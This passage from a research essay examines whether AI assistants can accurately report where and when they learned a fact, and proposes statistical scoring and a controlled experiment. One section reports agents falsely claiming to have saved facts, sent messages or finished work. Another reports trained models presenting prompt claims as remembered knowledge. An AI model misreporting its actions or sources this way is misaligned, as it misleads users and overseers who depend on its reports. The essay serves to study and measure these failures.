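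Rubin and colleagues cite Zilu Tang, Jongin Kim and colleagues (2026), who found that accurate reports of an internal signal can depend on cues that merely correlate with it. Training on interventions, in which researchers change the signal themselves, reduced this dependence. An intervention can change the signal while leaving a correlated cue unchanged, so a model that follows the cue gets the example wrong and training corrects the model. This only works for cues that the interventions separate from the signal, so another cue could still mislead the model on a new kind of change.

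Developers could teach the same names to two copies of the assistant, one three months before training a reporting adapter and the other the night before, then train that single adapter on both copies to report recency. The names would then give no clue to the right answer. Developers would also have to vary how much each copy practised the names, or the adapter might learn to report the amount of practice instead of recency.

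Cues in the prompt can distort the reports too. In *Self-Reports Do Not Identify Self-Models*, Konrad altered activations in three open models and asked them about emotion-like states. Example answers from the wrong source shifted the models' reports towards that source, even though the alteration stayed the same. Tying the question explicitly to the mechanism reduced this shift.

If an assistant trains every night, its reports must also stay accurate as its weights change. Guo, Ruis and colleagues report somewhat encouraging results in *Introspective Coupling*. They trained models to explain the predictions of other, similar models, and the explanations often matched the trained model's own current behaviour better than the behaviour they were meant to explain. This happened only while the training explanations stayed close enough to the trained model's own behaviour. But recency labels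 go out of date quickly, since a fact correctly labelled "new" on Tuesday should be labelled "old" by the end of the year.

### Reading a weight update from outside

Chen, Lin and Shao (2026), in *Imprint Reader*, trained one model to describe what another had learned. They begin by training a temporary copy of Qwen3-14B on questions and answers about a single fact. They then calculate how its weights changed:

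weight update = weights after training − weights before training

Chen and colleagues keep the update and discard the questions and answers. They add the update to the weights of the Reader, a second copy of Qwen3-14B, and ask the Reader what it has just learned, without hinting at the fact. They score its answer against a standard statement of the fact and adjust the Reader's own weights to make that statement more likely, leaving the update unchanged. Then they remove the update and repeat the process with another.

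This training uses 8,592 facts and as many behaviours, so that the Reader learns to interpret updates in general instead of memorising a few. In a quarter of the examples, the update is either zero or random noise, and the Reader has to answer that it contains nothing new. This discourages it from reporting new content that isn't there.

For updates it had not seen in training, the Reader correctly described 2% of the facts and 16% of the behaviours at least once in 100 attempts, as judged by another model. The botanist would get only one answer, and even with 100 would have no way to pick out a correct one.

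The Reader still extracted some information. Each token of the right description was, on average, about 13% more probable with the correct update than with an update for a different item of the same type. This suggests that checking a proposed fact against an update may be easier than naming the fact from scratch, but an average difference doesn't establish how often such a check would succeed. Each update Chen and colleagues tested contained only one fact or behaviour, whereas an assistant might learn dozens of facts overnight.

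A step in their preparation suggests a simpler way to find out when a model learned a fact. To check that each update had worked, they kept only facts that the model couldn't give when asked before training but could afterwards. If the botanist's assistant saved a copy of its adapter every night, an engineer could ask each copy for the greenhouse's name and find the first one that answered correctly. This would identify the night the assistant learned the name, without a Reader. However, a lucky guess or a failure of recall could mislead the engineer, and someone would have to know which fact to ask about.

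Both methods are measurements, not self-reports. The assistant that learned the fact still can't describe the change, although the Reader can appear to introspect because it temporarily contains the update and answers a question about what it has learned. Someone else has to save the assistant's weights from before and after it learned the fact, subtract them, and give the result to a model trained to describe the difference. MIT CSAIL's *Introspective Interpretability* includes privileged access in its definition of introspection, which rules out a description that anyone with both sets of weights could obtain. Such a description could still be more useful to the botanist than a self-report, if it became accurate enough.

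Another approach is to train a separate decoder to read the model's activations. In *Predictive Concept Decoders*, Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) injected concepts into Llama 3.1 8B and asked both the model and such a decoder what the model was thinking about. The decoder named a directly relevant concept much more often than Llama did, even though it had not been trained on activations altered in this way. To report how recently a fact was taught, a decoder would have to rely on something like the signal that Krasheninnikov and colleagues found, so it would also confuse recent facts with heavily practised ones.

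### What a record should contain

A written record avoids these problems because the software can save a fact's source and date when the fact arrives. To answer the botanist on Friday, the software would need at least these entries.

| Entry | Example | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Who supplied the fact | The botanist, in a chat | A guess by the assistant can look like her own statement |
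| The original wording | "We've named the new greenhouse Pelican" | A summary can remove a "probably" |
| When she said it | Monday's date | The date of the latest rewrite can look like the date of the lesson |
| Where the fact is now | Tuesday night's adapter; note deleted | The assistant can't tell whether consolidation has happened |
| Later corrections | None | An old fact can look current |

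The record has to be kept after the note is gone, because the adapter may not contain the source and date. The assistant doesn't look anything up when it answers "Pelican" from its weights, so the software should search for the record when a user asks "How do you know?"

### How memory systems lose the source

Zhan and colleagues measured how often this information disappears when a model condenses conversations into notes. They wrote 350 pairs of conversation histories in which the user stated a claim directly in one version, while the same claim came from a source such as a tool or an assistant's suggestion in the other and the user never endorsed it.

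Across their 49 combinations of memory-writing method and model, the notes left out 74.0% of the unendorsed claims, stored 17.8% as though the source had more authority than it did, and stored only 8.2% with the source's limits intact. More than two-thirds of the claims that reached the notes therefore gained authority. A low error rate can be misleading when a model leaves out most of the claims. GPT-5.5 gave too much authority to only 5.2% of the claims, but it kept only 11.2% of them.

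When Zhan and colleagues told the models only which claim to keep, 55.8% of the unendorsed claims gained authority. The figure fell to 9.9% when they also told the models to preserve who made the claim, any uncertainty and whether the user had endorsed it.

They then gave models a finished note and a task that depended on it. With the source removed, the models acted on the claim in 50.3% of cases where they shouldn't have and 49.4% of cases where they should have, so they could not tell the two kinds of case apart. Mentioning the source in the note's text reduced the wrong actions only to 40.5%. A separate label specifying the claim's authority reduced them to 5.8%, or 2.7% when the text also mentioned the source.

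In a test of the whole process, another model identified which message supported each note, and a fixed rule labelled the note according to the speaker's role. The labels reduced unauthorised actions from 16.9% to zero and barely changed the share of permitted tasks completed, which went from 39.7% to 40.0%. The rule could assign these labels because the system's log already recorded who had written each message. These tests scored actions, and nobody asked the models where a claim had come from.

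*Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) found that two memory products, mem0 and LangMem, turned tentative remarks into confident facts in all ten test cases. For example, a remark that "a user mentioned Alice was promoted" became a note that Alice had administrator clearance. A store that kept each message word for word never did this. In all four test sessions where an outdated remark went uncorrected, both products kept it as a fact without marking it as outdated.

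The wording of the notes affected decisions more than their stated source did. Kwon had five models decide who should get access to a system. The models trusted a note that confidently called Alice an administrator, whether it named no source or a forged "system of record". Adding "a user states" made a large difference to only one model. Changing the note to say that she was "probably" an administrator made all five more cautious.

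An "unverified" tag was less reliable, lowering the rate of wrongly granted requests from 72% to between 28% and 52%, depending on the model. Telling the models to distrust the note made them refer every decision to someone else, even when the note was correct. When Kwon gave three models a trustworthy staff directory to check against, they made every decision correctly. The scenarios were small and hand-built, but they suggest that adding a warning to a note does not replace keeping the original message. The labels in Zhan and colleagues' tests may have worked better because they covered what a claim could authorise, not just whether anyone had checked it.

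A note can also overstate a passing remark. In *Remembered as Brief* (2026), five models wrote notes after everyday chats, on subjects such as organising a garage, in which the user made a passing remark. The notes mentioned anxiety, numbers or forms in 78% to 100% of cases with the remark and at most 5% of cases without it. The authors conclude that the models turned the remark into a lasting trait. An assistant that later told the user "you said you're like this" would be misreporting the conversation.

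### When the assistant only claims to have saved something

A record can't help if the assistant says "I'll remember that" but writes nothing. There seem to be no measurements of this failure, but AI agents make similar false claims about other actions. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes agents that claimed to have sent messages, uploaded files or completed bookings without taking the necessary steps. One said it could see a payment confirmation that had not appeared on its screen, then created calendar events from reservation details it had never seen. Such false claims can end up in a memory store as facts.

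*AgentSWE* (2026) tests agents that build or modify other agents. In 13 of the 33 runs that produced a modified agent, logs or outputs contradicted that agent's claims. In the benchmark's other tasks, all nine unsupported final reports were claims of complete work, and the records contradicted none of the 21 reports of failure or partial completion. If reports about memory follow the same pattern, a model's claim that it saved a fact deserves more suspicion than its statement that it couldn't.

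*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) counts 679 user reports of agents misrepresenting what they had done, 10.3% of the reports in the study. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) cites an analysis of 20,574 coding sessions in which inaccurate self-reporting made up 22.58% of the episodes of misaligned behaviour. Both figures are shares of cases where something had gone wrong, so they don't measure how likely a given claim is to be false.

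The software could prevent most of this if it, rather than the model, confirmed a save after reading the new entry back from the store. Checking only that the model requested a save isn't enough, because the request can fail or store the wrong text.

### Training that makes models omit the source

Training can also make provenance reports worse. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, trained models to treat a fact in the prompt as their own knowledge, for use in safety tests. When the original Qwen3-8B went along with a false fact from its prompt, it almost always said the fact came from the prompt. The trained versions said this less often.

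Qwen3-8B accepted a new false fact without mentioning the prompt in about 54% of its answers to simple questions after training on 100 facts, and in about 76% after training on 4,000. In a separate test, the original model did this 8% of the time. The paper's headline figures, a rise from 9% to 86%, are harder to interpret because they may include answers that mentioned the prompt.

In some of their reasoning, the trained models falsely described claims from their prompts as memories. When its prompt contained a claim about the film stock used for *The Godfather*, the trained Qwen3-8B wrote "I remember that" before repeating the claim. It introduced an invented announcement about Tom Hanks's retirement in the same way. If the botanist's assistant did this with a note, it would present something it had just read as something it had long known.

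The effect varied. Qwen3.6-27B accepted about 90% of the false facts after training, but it accepted them without mentioning the prompt at most 20% of the time. The smaller models also continued to cite the prompt more often for events after their knowledge cutoff. The researchers counted whether models mentioned the source while answering other questions, so a model that left it out might still have named it correctly if asked.

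Sutradhar and Roger warn that training against mentions of the prompt makes their own measure of belief harder to trust, because a model may learn to stop mentioning a source without believing the fact any more deeply. Similarly, developers might train an ordinary assistant to use its memories without constantly saying "according to my notes", and accidentally make it less reliable at reporting where a fact came from. The record in the memory store would still be correct, so the software should let the botanist open it directly rather than rely on the model's description.

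## How should a report of provenance or recency be scored?

A good score separates a model's ability to tell two memory states apart from its tendency to give a particular answer regardless of the state. In Mouchon's probe, for example, the assistant described 71% of consolidated facts and 42% of freshly taught facts as established knowledge. Together, these rates are weak evidence of a small difference.

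### From two percentages to a score

Mouchon reports percentages without counts. The paper mentions eight facts, three seeds and a "twenty-four-trial probe", which could mean 24 answers for each state or 24 in total. It is fairly safe to infer 24 for each state, because both reported percentages are possible with that count, while 12 answers per state can't produce 71% (8 of 12 is 67% and 9 of 12 is 75%).

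| | Described as established | Not described as established |
|---|---|---|
| Consolidated facts | 17 | 7 |
| Freshly taught facts | 10 | 14 |

Suppose that "established" is the right answer for a consolidated fact and the wrong one for a fresh fact. This is generous, since the judge may have been scoring tone. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of the share of right answers in each state:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (17/24 + 14/24) = 64.6%

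Balanced accuracy is the average of a model's accuracy on fresh facts and its accuracy on consolidated ones, so guessing scores 50%. Averaging matters when a test has more facts in one state than in the other. With 90 consolidated facts and 10 fresh ones, a model that always said "established" would get 90% of its answers right, but its balanced accuracy would be 50%.

A score of 64.6% would be more impressive if the model had chosen from four options. Izawa and colleagues had to compare tests with two and three options, so they rescaled each accuracy to make guessing 0 and a perfect score 1:

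chance-corrected accuracy = (accuracy − chance) ÷ (1 − chance)

Mouchon's result becomes (0.646 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5, or 0.29. With four options, the same accuracy would give 0.53.

### Sensitivity and bias

Signal detection theory describes the same answers with two numbers. One is d′, calculated here as in the word-pair tests, and the other is the *criterion*, c, which shows which answer the model leans towards:

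d′ = z(17/24) − z(10/24) = 0.55 + 0.21 = 0.76

c = −½ × [z(17/24) + z(10/24)] = −½ × (0.55 − 0.21) = −0.17

The negative criterion indicates a slight bias towards answering "established". If all 48 answers were independent, the 95% interval for d′ would run from about 0.03 to 1.49, so the probe could barely distinguish a trivial ability from a substantial one.

Some models give nearly the same answer every time, which leaves little to score. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked six open base models and their post-trained versions whether German texts came from a person or an AI. In 23 of 36 conditions, the model gave the same answer for more than 95% of the texts. Laubrock therefore compared the probabilities of the two possible answers, which still varied from text to text. Anyone with access to a model's probabilities can do the same with "recent" and "established".

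The order of the options can affect a model's answer more than the item does. On one set of short chat messages, the base version of OLMo 2 answered "AI" 89% of the time with the options in one order and never with them reversed. A recency test should therefore present every question in both orders and average the results.

### How much does an answer tell the listener?

Before the assistant answers, a listener who knows only that the two states are equally common has one bit of uncertainty, the same as before a coin toss. *Mutual information* measures how much of that uncertainty the answer removes. It uses the entropy of a yes-or-no answer, h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p):

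information = h(27/48) − ½ × [h(17/24) + h(10/24)] = 0.989 − 0.925 ≈ 0.06 bits

So one of the assistant's answers removes about 6% of the listener's uncertainty. Even that figure is slightly too high, because random answers rarely split evenly. With 48 answers, pure guessing would appear to carry about 0.015 bits on average.

By this measure, the assistant's perfect record on source scores zero bits, because the right answer was "memory" every time, which left no uncertainty to remove. The same record on a mix of taught and pretrained facts would have scored up to one bit.

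Information does not depend on whether the answers are right. A model that always called new facts old and old facts new would score a full bit, because a listener could reverse its answers. Its d′ would be strongly negative, like that of the Gemma model whose labels Ranjan and colleagues found reversed after feedback. An evaluation should therefore report information together with balanced accuracy or d′.

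### Remembering and guessing

Psychologists face a similar problem when people guess where a memory came from. *Multinomial Processing Models of Source Monitoring* (Batchelder and Riefer, 1990) proposed models that estimate memory and guessing separately. In a typical experiment, people study items from two sources, then label each test item as source A, source B or new.

*The contribution of semantic control to elaborative episodic encoding* describes a widely used later version, the two-high-threshold model. A person recognises an old item with probability D and, if so, identifies its source with probability d. If either step fails, the person guesses. The parameter b is the chance of guessing that an unrecognised item is old, while a and g describe guesses about the source of recognised and unrecognised items, respectively.

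Mouchon's probe allows a much simpler version. Assume that the assistant always recognised the fact as one it had been taught, so that D is 1 and b drops out. That leaves d, the chance that it identified the fact's state, and a single guessing parameter, here called g, the chance that it guessed "established":

share of consolidated facts called established = d + (1 − d)g = 17/24

share of fresh facts called established = (1 − d)g = 10/24

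Subtracting the second line from the first gives d = 7/24, or about 0.29. Then g = (10/24) ÷ (17/24) = 10/17, or about 0.59. The probe's result is what one would expect from a model that identified the state 29% of the time and otherwise guessed, choosing "established" in 59% of its guesses.

d equals the chance-corrected accuracy, but reporting d is a stronger claim because it describes how the answers arose. It assumes that the assistant either identifies a fact's state or has no information about it, that it is equally good at identifying both states, and that it guesses in the same way for both. Two percentages can't test these assumptions, because a statistical model with two free parameters can fit any two percentages exactly. If the assistant could identify only consolidated facts and guessed about all the fresh ones, d would be 0.50 for the consolidated facts, whereas if it could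 identify only fresh facts, d would be 0.41 for those.

Researchers have long argued about the all-or-nothing assumption. Batchelder, Riefer and Hu, who invented the approach, defended it against a critic as a good approximation in *Measuring Memory Factors in Source Monitoring* (1994). *Signal Detection and Threshold Models of Source Memory* describes five experiments that changed people's bias and found the two approaches at least equally valid as measurement tools.

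Signal detection theory and the threshold model do make different predictions. Suppose Mouchon's model used "established" more readily, applying it to 70% of fresh facts. Signal detection theory, with d′ fixed at 0.76, predicts that the model would also apply the word to about 90% of consolidated facts. The threshold model, with d fixed at 0.29, predicts 99%.

One way to create such a shift is to tell the model how common each answer is. Laubrock told models that either 20% or 80% of the texts came from an AI. In the 14 comparisons where the answers had room to move, the criterion shifted reliably in all 14 and d′ in three. This is decent support for using d′ with language models, but also a reason to keep the wording the same when comparing two states.

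### How strong is the evidence?

*Fisher's exact test* estimates how likely chance is to produce a gap at least as large as Mouchon's. If the 27 "established" answers were distributed at random among the 48 trials, a split at least as uneven as 17 to 10, in either direction, would occur about 8% of the time (p = 0.08). An ordinary chi-squared test, which is less cautious with small samples, gives p = 0.04. The result is at the edge of what researchers usually accept as evidence, even before allowing for the repeated facts.

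Both tests treat the 48 answers as independent. But if something about a fact leads the model to call it established, the model will probably do so under all three seeds. Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) explains that answers within a group count as a single observation if they always agree. Allowing for groups of related questions made the standard error on one reading test three times as large.

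Some of Mouchon's repeats must have disagreed, because neither 17 nor 10 is a multiple of three. The paper doesn't give results for each fact, so readers can't tell how often the repeats disagreed. If they had all agreed, each state would have supplied eight observations. Even a slightly larger gap than Mouchon's, 6 of 8 against 3 of 8, would then give a p-value of 0.31.

It would be better to compare each fact with itself, since the same eight facts were tested in both states. The totals fit very different results for the individual facts. Seven facts may each have gained one "established" answer after sleep, while the eighth stayed the same. Chance would make all seven changes go the same way only 1.6% of the time. Or two facts may have gone from zero "established" answers to three and another gained one, while five stayed the same. The total gain is still seven, but chance would make all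 three changes go the same way 25% of the time.

Testing twenty-four different facts would have given stronger evidence, because a quirk of one fact could affect only one answer per state. It would also have better shown how the assistant handles facts in general.

### What a high score could still hide

Even a large and reliable gap can have an uninteresting cause. Each control in the table removes one.

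| Control | How to apply it to memory | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Sham trials | Run the consolidation process without moving the fact | The model reports a change whenever it is asked about one |
| Matched random changes | Train a copy on unrelated material that alters its output just as much | The model reacts to any disturbance |
| Text-only observer | Give another model the same visible text | The answer was available from the text |
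| Identical prompts | Use exactly the same text for both states | A label, date or instruction gives the state away |
| Balanced exposure and familiarity | Give new and old facts equal practice, and rotate facts between states | The model reports practice, or recognises a kind of fact |
| Blind judging | Hide the state from whoever classifies the answers | The judge's expectations create the gap |
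| Separate scores | Score source, recency and confidence independently | Success at one hides failure at another |

Ferrara points out that a random change usually disturbs a model's output less than a targeted change of the same size, so matching size alone makes the targeted change look too distinctive. Ferrara instead adjusted the random change to shift the model's next-word probabilities by the same amount as the targeted one. The two shifts were within about 1% of each other for Qwen2.5-7B, but for Mistral-7B the random change had about 40% more effect than the targeted one. Researchers should report how close the match was.

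The observer should be as strong as possible. Ferrara proposes taking the best score from three observers: an unaltered copy of the same model, a stronger model, and a classifier trained on the visible outputs. The experiments used only the unaltered copy. That was enough because no model's report passed even that test, but a positive result would need all three observers.

*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) shows that an outside observer can predict a model's behaviour about as well as the model can. Researchers asked models to predict their own behaviour in nine evaluations. The correlation between predictions and behaviour was 0.24 when a model saw the exact test items and 0.28 when the question was about "capable AI agents in general". Other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behaviour at least as well as its own answers did. Likewise, an assistant might say "I learned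 that recently" about a private name based on the general pattern that assistants often learn such names recently.

The judge in Mouchon's probe is another possible weak point. Moving four of the 48 answers to the other category, two in each state, could reduce the gap from 29 percentage points to 12.5. A forced choice between fixed answers needs no judge. If an experiment uses free text, at least two people should classify the answers without knowing which state each came from, and the researchers should report how often they agreed.

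Researchers also need to decide before the experiment how to score answers that fit no category. Ferrara's pooled d′ was 0.004 with unreadable answers dropped and −0.122 with them counted as reports of no change.

### When a model shows no difference

A finding of no difference may mean only that the test was too small. Suppose Mouchon had found that the assistant described exactly half the facts as established in both states. With 24 independent answers per state, the 90% interval for the gap would run from about −24 to +24 percentage points. Mouchon could not conclude from this that the assistant was unable to tell the states apart.

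An *equivalence test* checks whether a difference is small enough to ignore, rather than whether one exists. Researchers choose the largest difference they would consider unimportant, then test separately whether the true difference is below the upper limit and whether it is above the lower limit. If the data pass both one-sided tests at the 5% level, the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within the limits, and researchers conclude that any difference is too small to matter.

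Large samples create the opposite problem, which an equivalence test also solves. In Ferrara's most precise comparison, the interval for d′ ran from 0.0017 to 0.0062, which excludes zero, so the effect would have been significant in an ordinary test. But the equivalence test showed that the advantage over guessing was below 0.15 percentage points of AUROC, which is too small for anyone to use.

Ferrara calculated the tightest limit that the data supported, whereas *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) fixes its limits in advance. Fixed limits are better when the result will decide whether people should rely on a report, since nobody can then adjust them to suit the outcome. Reporting the tightest limit as well has no drawback.

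That method also compares two samples from the same model, where no true effect can exist, and includes known positive cases that the test should detect. A memory experiment needs both controls. Without a model known to be able to report recency, a failure might come from the questions instead of the models.

### When the answers are right

A model can answer accurately by relying on the wrong cue, and controls remove only the cues that researchers have thought of. Checking Lindsey's grounding condition therefore requires a causal test that changes the memory state while keeping every visible word the same.

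Afendulev and colleagues did this for answers drawn from documents by transplanting caches. For facts in the weights, researchers can compare copies of a model that learned the same fact at different times.

The change must not alter anything else that could explain the report. A copy that has forgotten the greenhouse's name may say it never learned the name, but then its report has changed only because its recall has. Researchers therefore have to check that the copy still answers "Pelican" after the change. They also need to compare the change with random changes of equal impact, since almost any strong enough disturbance can alter what a model says.

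### A decisive experiment

The experiment proposed here randomly divides 500 invented facts of the same form, such as the names of imaginary buildings, into five sets of 100. Each of five copies of one open model holds the sets in a different arrangement.

| Copy | In the chat | In a stored note | In the latest training | In earlier training | Never taught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C | D | E |
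| 2 | B | C | D | E | A |
| 3 | C | D | E | A | B |
| 4 | D | E | A | B | C |
| 5 | E | A | B | C | D |

Every fact appears once in every state, so no set can look newer just because of its content. For example, copy 1 learned set C in its latest training, copy 5 learned it earlier, and copy 4 never learned it. All three get the same prompt when asked about a fact from set C. The prompt explains how the system stores and trains on facts, and includes a short chat and some notes about unrelated facts. When the tested fact should be in the chat or the notes, it replaces one of the unrelated facts there.

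Each copy trains on its earlier set, then on several sessions of unrelated facts, then on its latest set. The step size and the number of updates stay the same throughout. Half the facts in each set get 10 varied practice exchanges and the other half get 30. The amount of practice varies because Krasheninnikov and colleagues found that extra practice made facts score as newer on their probes. If the reports depend on the amount of practice, the copies should tend to call heavily practised old facts new.

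The main practical risk is that the model forgets the earlier facts. Researchers should run a pilot to choose a gap between the two training sessions that leaves at least 90% of those facts recallable. The main comparison then includes only facts the model can recall in both trained states. Researchers should report how many facts they excluded and repeat the comparison on facts recalled with similar confidence.

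**Sample size.** An 80% chance of detecting a gap as large as Mouchon's requires about 45 independent facts per state. The same chance of showing that a gap is smaller than 10 percentage points requires about 430 per state, assuming the true gap is zero. Starting with 500 leaves room to lose 70. These figures are higher than necessary because they leave out the benefit of comparing each fact with itself. *evalci* (2026) describes software that does such calculations and accounts for answers linked by an item's difficulty.

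The whole experiment should run three times, with newly trained copies and new names each time, because facts within a copy share a training run, and five copies from a single run could all have the same quirk.

**Questions.** The model answers each question in a separate continuation of the same conversation, so that one answer can't influence the next:

- What is the building's name?
- Did the name come from this chat, a stored note or training, or have you never learned it?
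- Did you learn it in your latest training session or an earlier one?
- Which of these two names did you learn more recently?
- Could you have answered before your latest training session?
- How confident are you in your answer about when you learned it, from 0 to 100?

The main result comes from the question about the latest session, which applies only to the two trained states. The comparison between two names may be easier, and the indirect question tests whether the model has learned more than a fixed phrase. Researchers ask each question about a fact in four wordings, with the options in both orders, and average the eight answers into one score. More repeats would add little, so the effort is better spent on new facts. In Miller's worked example, asking each question four times halves the variance, but no number of repeats can reduce it by more than two-thirds.

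A single accuracy figure across all four places the model could have learned a fact would be misleading. An observer with only the text, and no access to the model's weights, could identify every fact in the chat or the notes, guess between the two training sessions, and be right 75% of the time. Accuracy at telling the two training sessions apart therefore needs its own score. The never-taught facts let researchers measure how often the model claims to have learned something it hasn't, and fit the full source-memory model. *TreeBUGS* describes software that can fit it while allowing for differences between test-takers, which here are the trained copies.

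**Probes.** Researchers train a linear probe on the model's activations just before it answers the recency question. They use half the facts for training and test whether the probe can classify the others as recent or earlier. They repeat this with shuffled labels to measure how accurate a probe can be by chance. In Ferrara's probes, which had 48 test examples, one shuffled run in twenty reached at least 62.5% accuracy. The known positive case is another copy of the model, trained on separate facts to answer the recency question correctly. If that copy also fails on new facts, the experiment can't show whether the other copies lack the ability.

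**Causal tests.** Researchers give each copy one more training session on unrelated facts, so the set it had learned last is no longer its latest. Its answers about that set should change from "latest" to "earlier". They should stay the same after a sham session, in which the software runs the same steps without changing the weights. Researchers can also push the activations along the probe's recency direction. This should change the copy's report of recency but not the name it gives for the building. Random pushes of equal impact should change neither.

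The table shows what would count as success. In it, "gap" means the share of latest-session facts that the model calls "latest" minus the share of earlier facts that it calls "latest".

| Claim | Result needed |
|---|---|
| The weights contain a recency signal | The probe beats 95% of the shuffled runs in all three repetitions |
| The model can report recency | The 95% interval for the gap is entirely above 10 points, and the model beats every observer |
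| The report isn't just about practice | The gap remains when the earlier facts had three times as much practice |
| The report depends on the memory state | The extra session changes it, and the sham session doesn't |
| People could rely on the report | Balanced accuracy is at least 90%, including after a change in the training method |
| The model has no useful ability | The 90% interval for the gap is entirely between −10 and +10 points |

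The 10-point limit is a judgement. A gap that size means a balanced accuracy of 55%, or one more right answer in every twenty than guessing would give, which is too little to help the botanist. With 430 facts, a true gap of 20 points would meet the reporting standard about 85% of the time in a single repetition. If a result meets neither the standard for reporting recency nor the standard for concluding that the model has no useful ability, it is inconclusive, and the researchers should add facts instead of choosing the interpretation they prefer.
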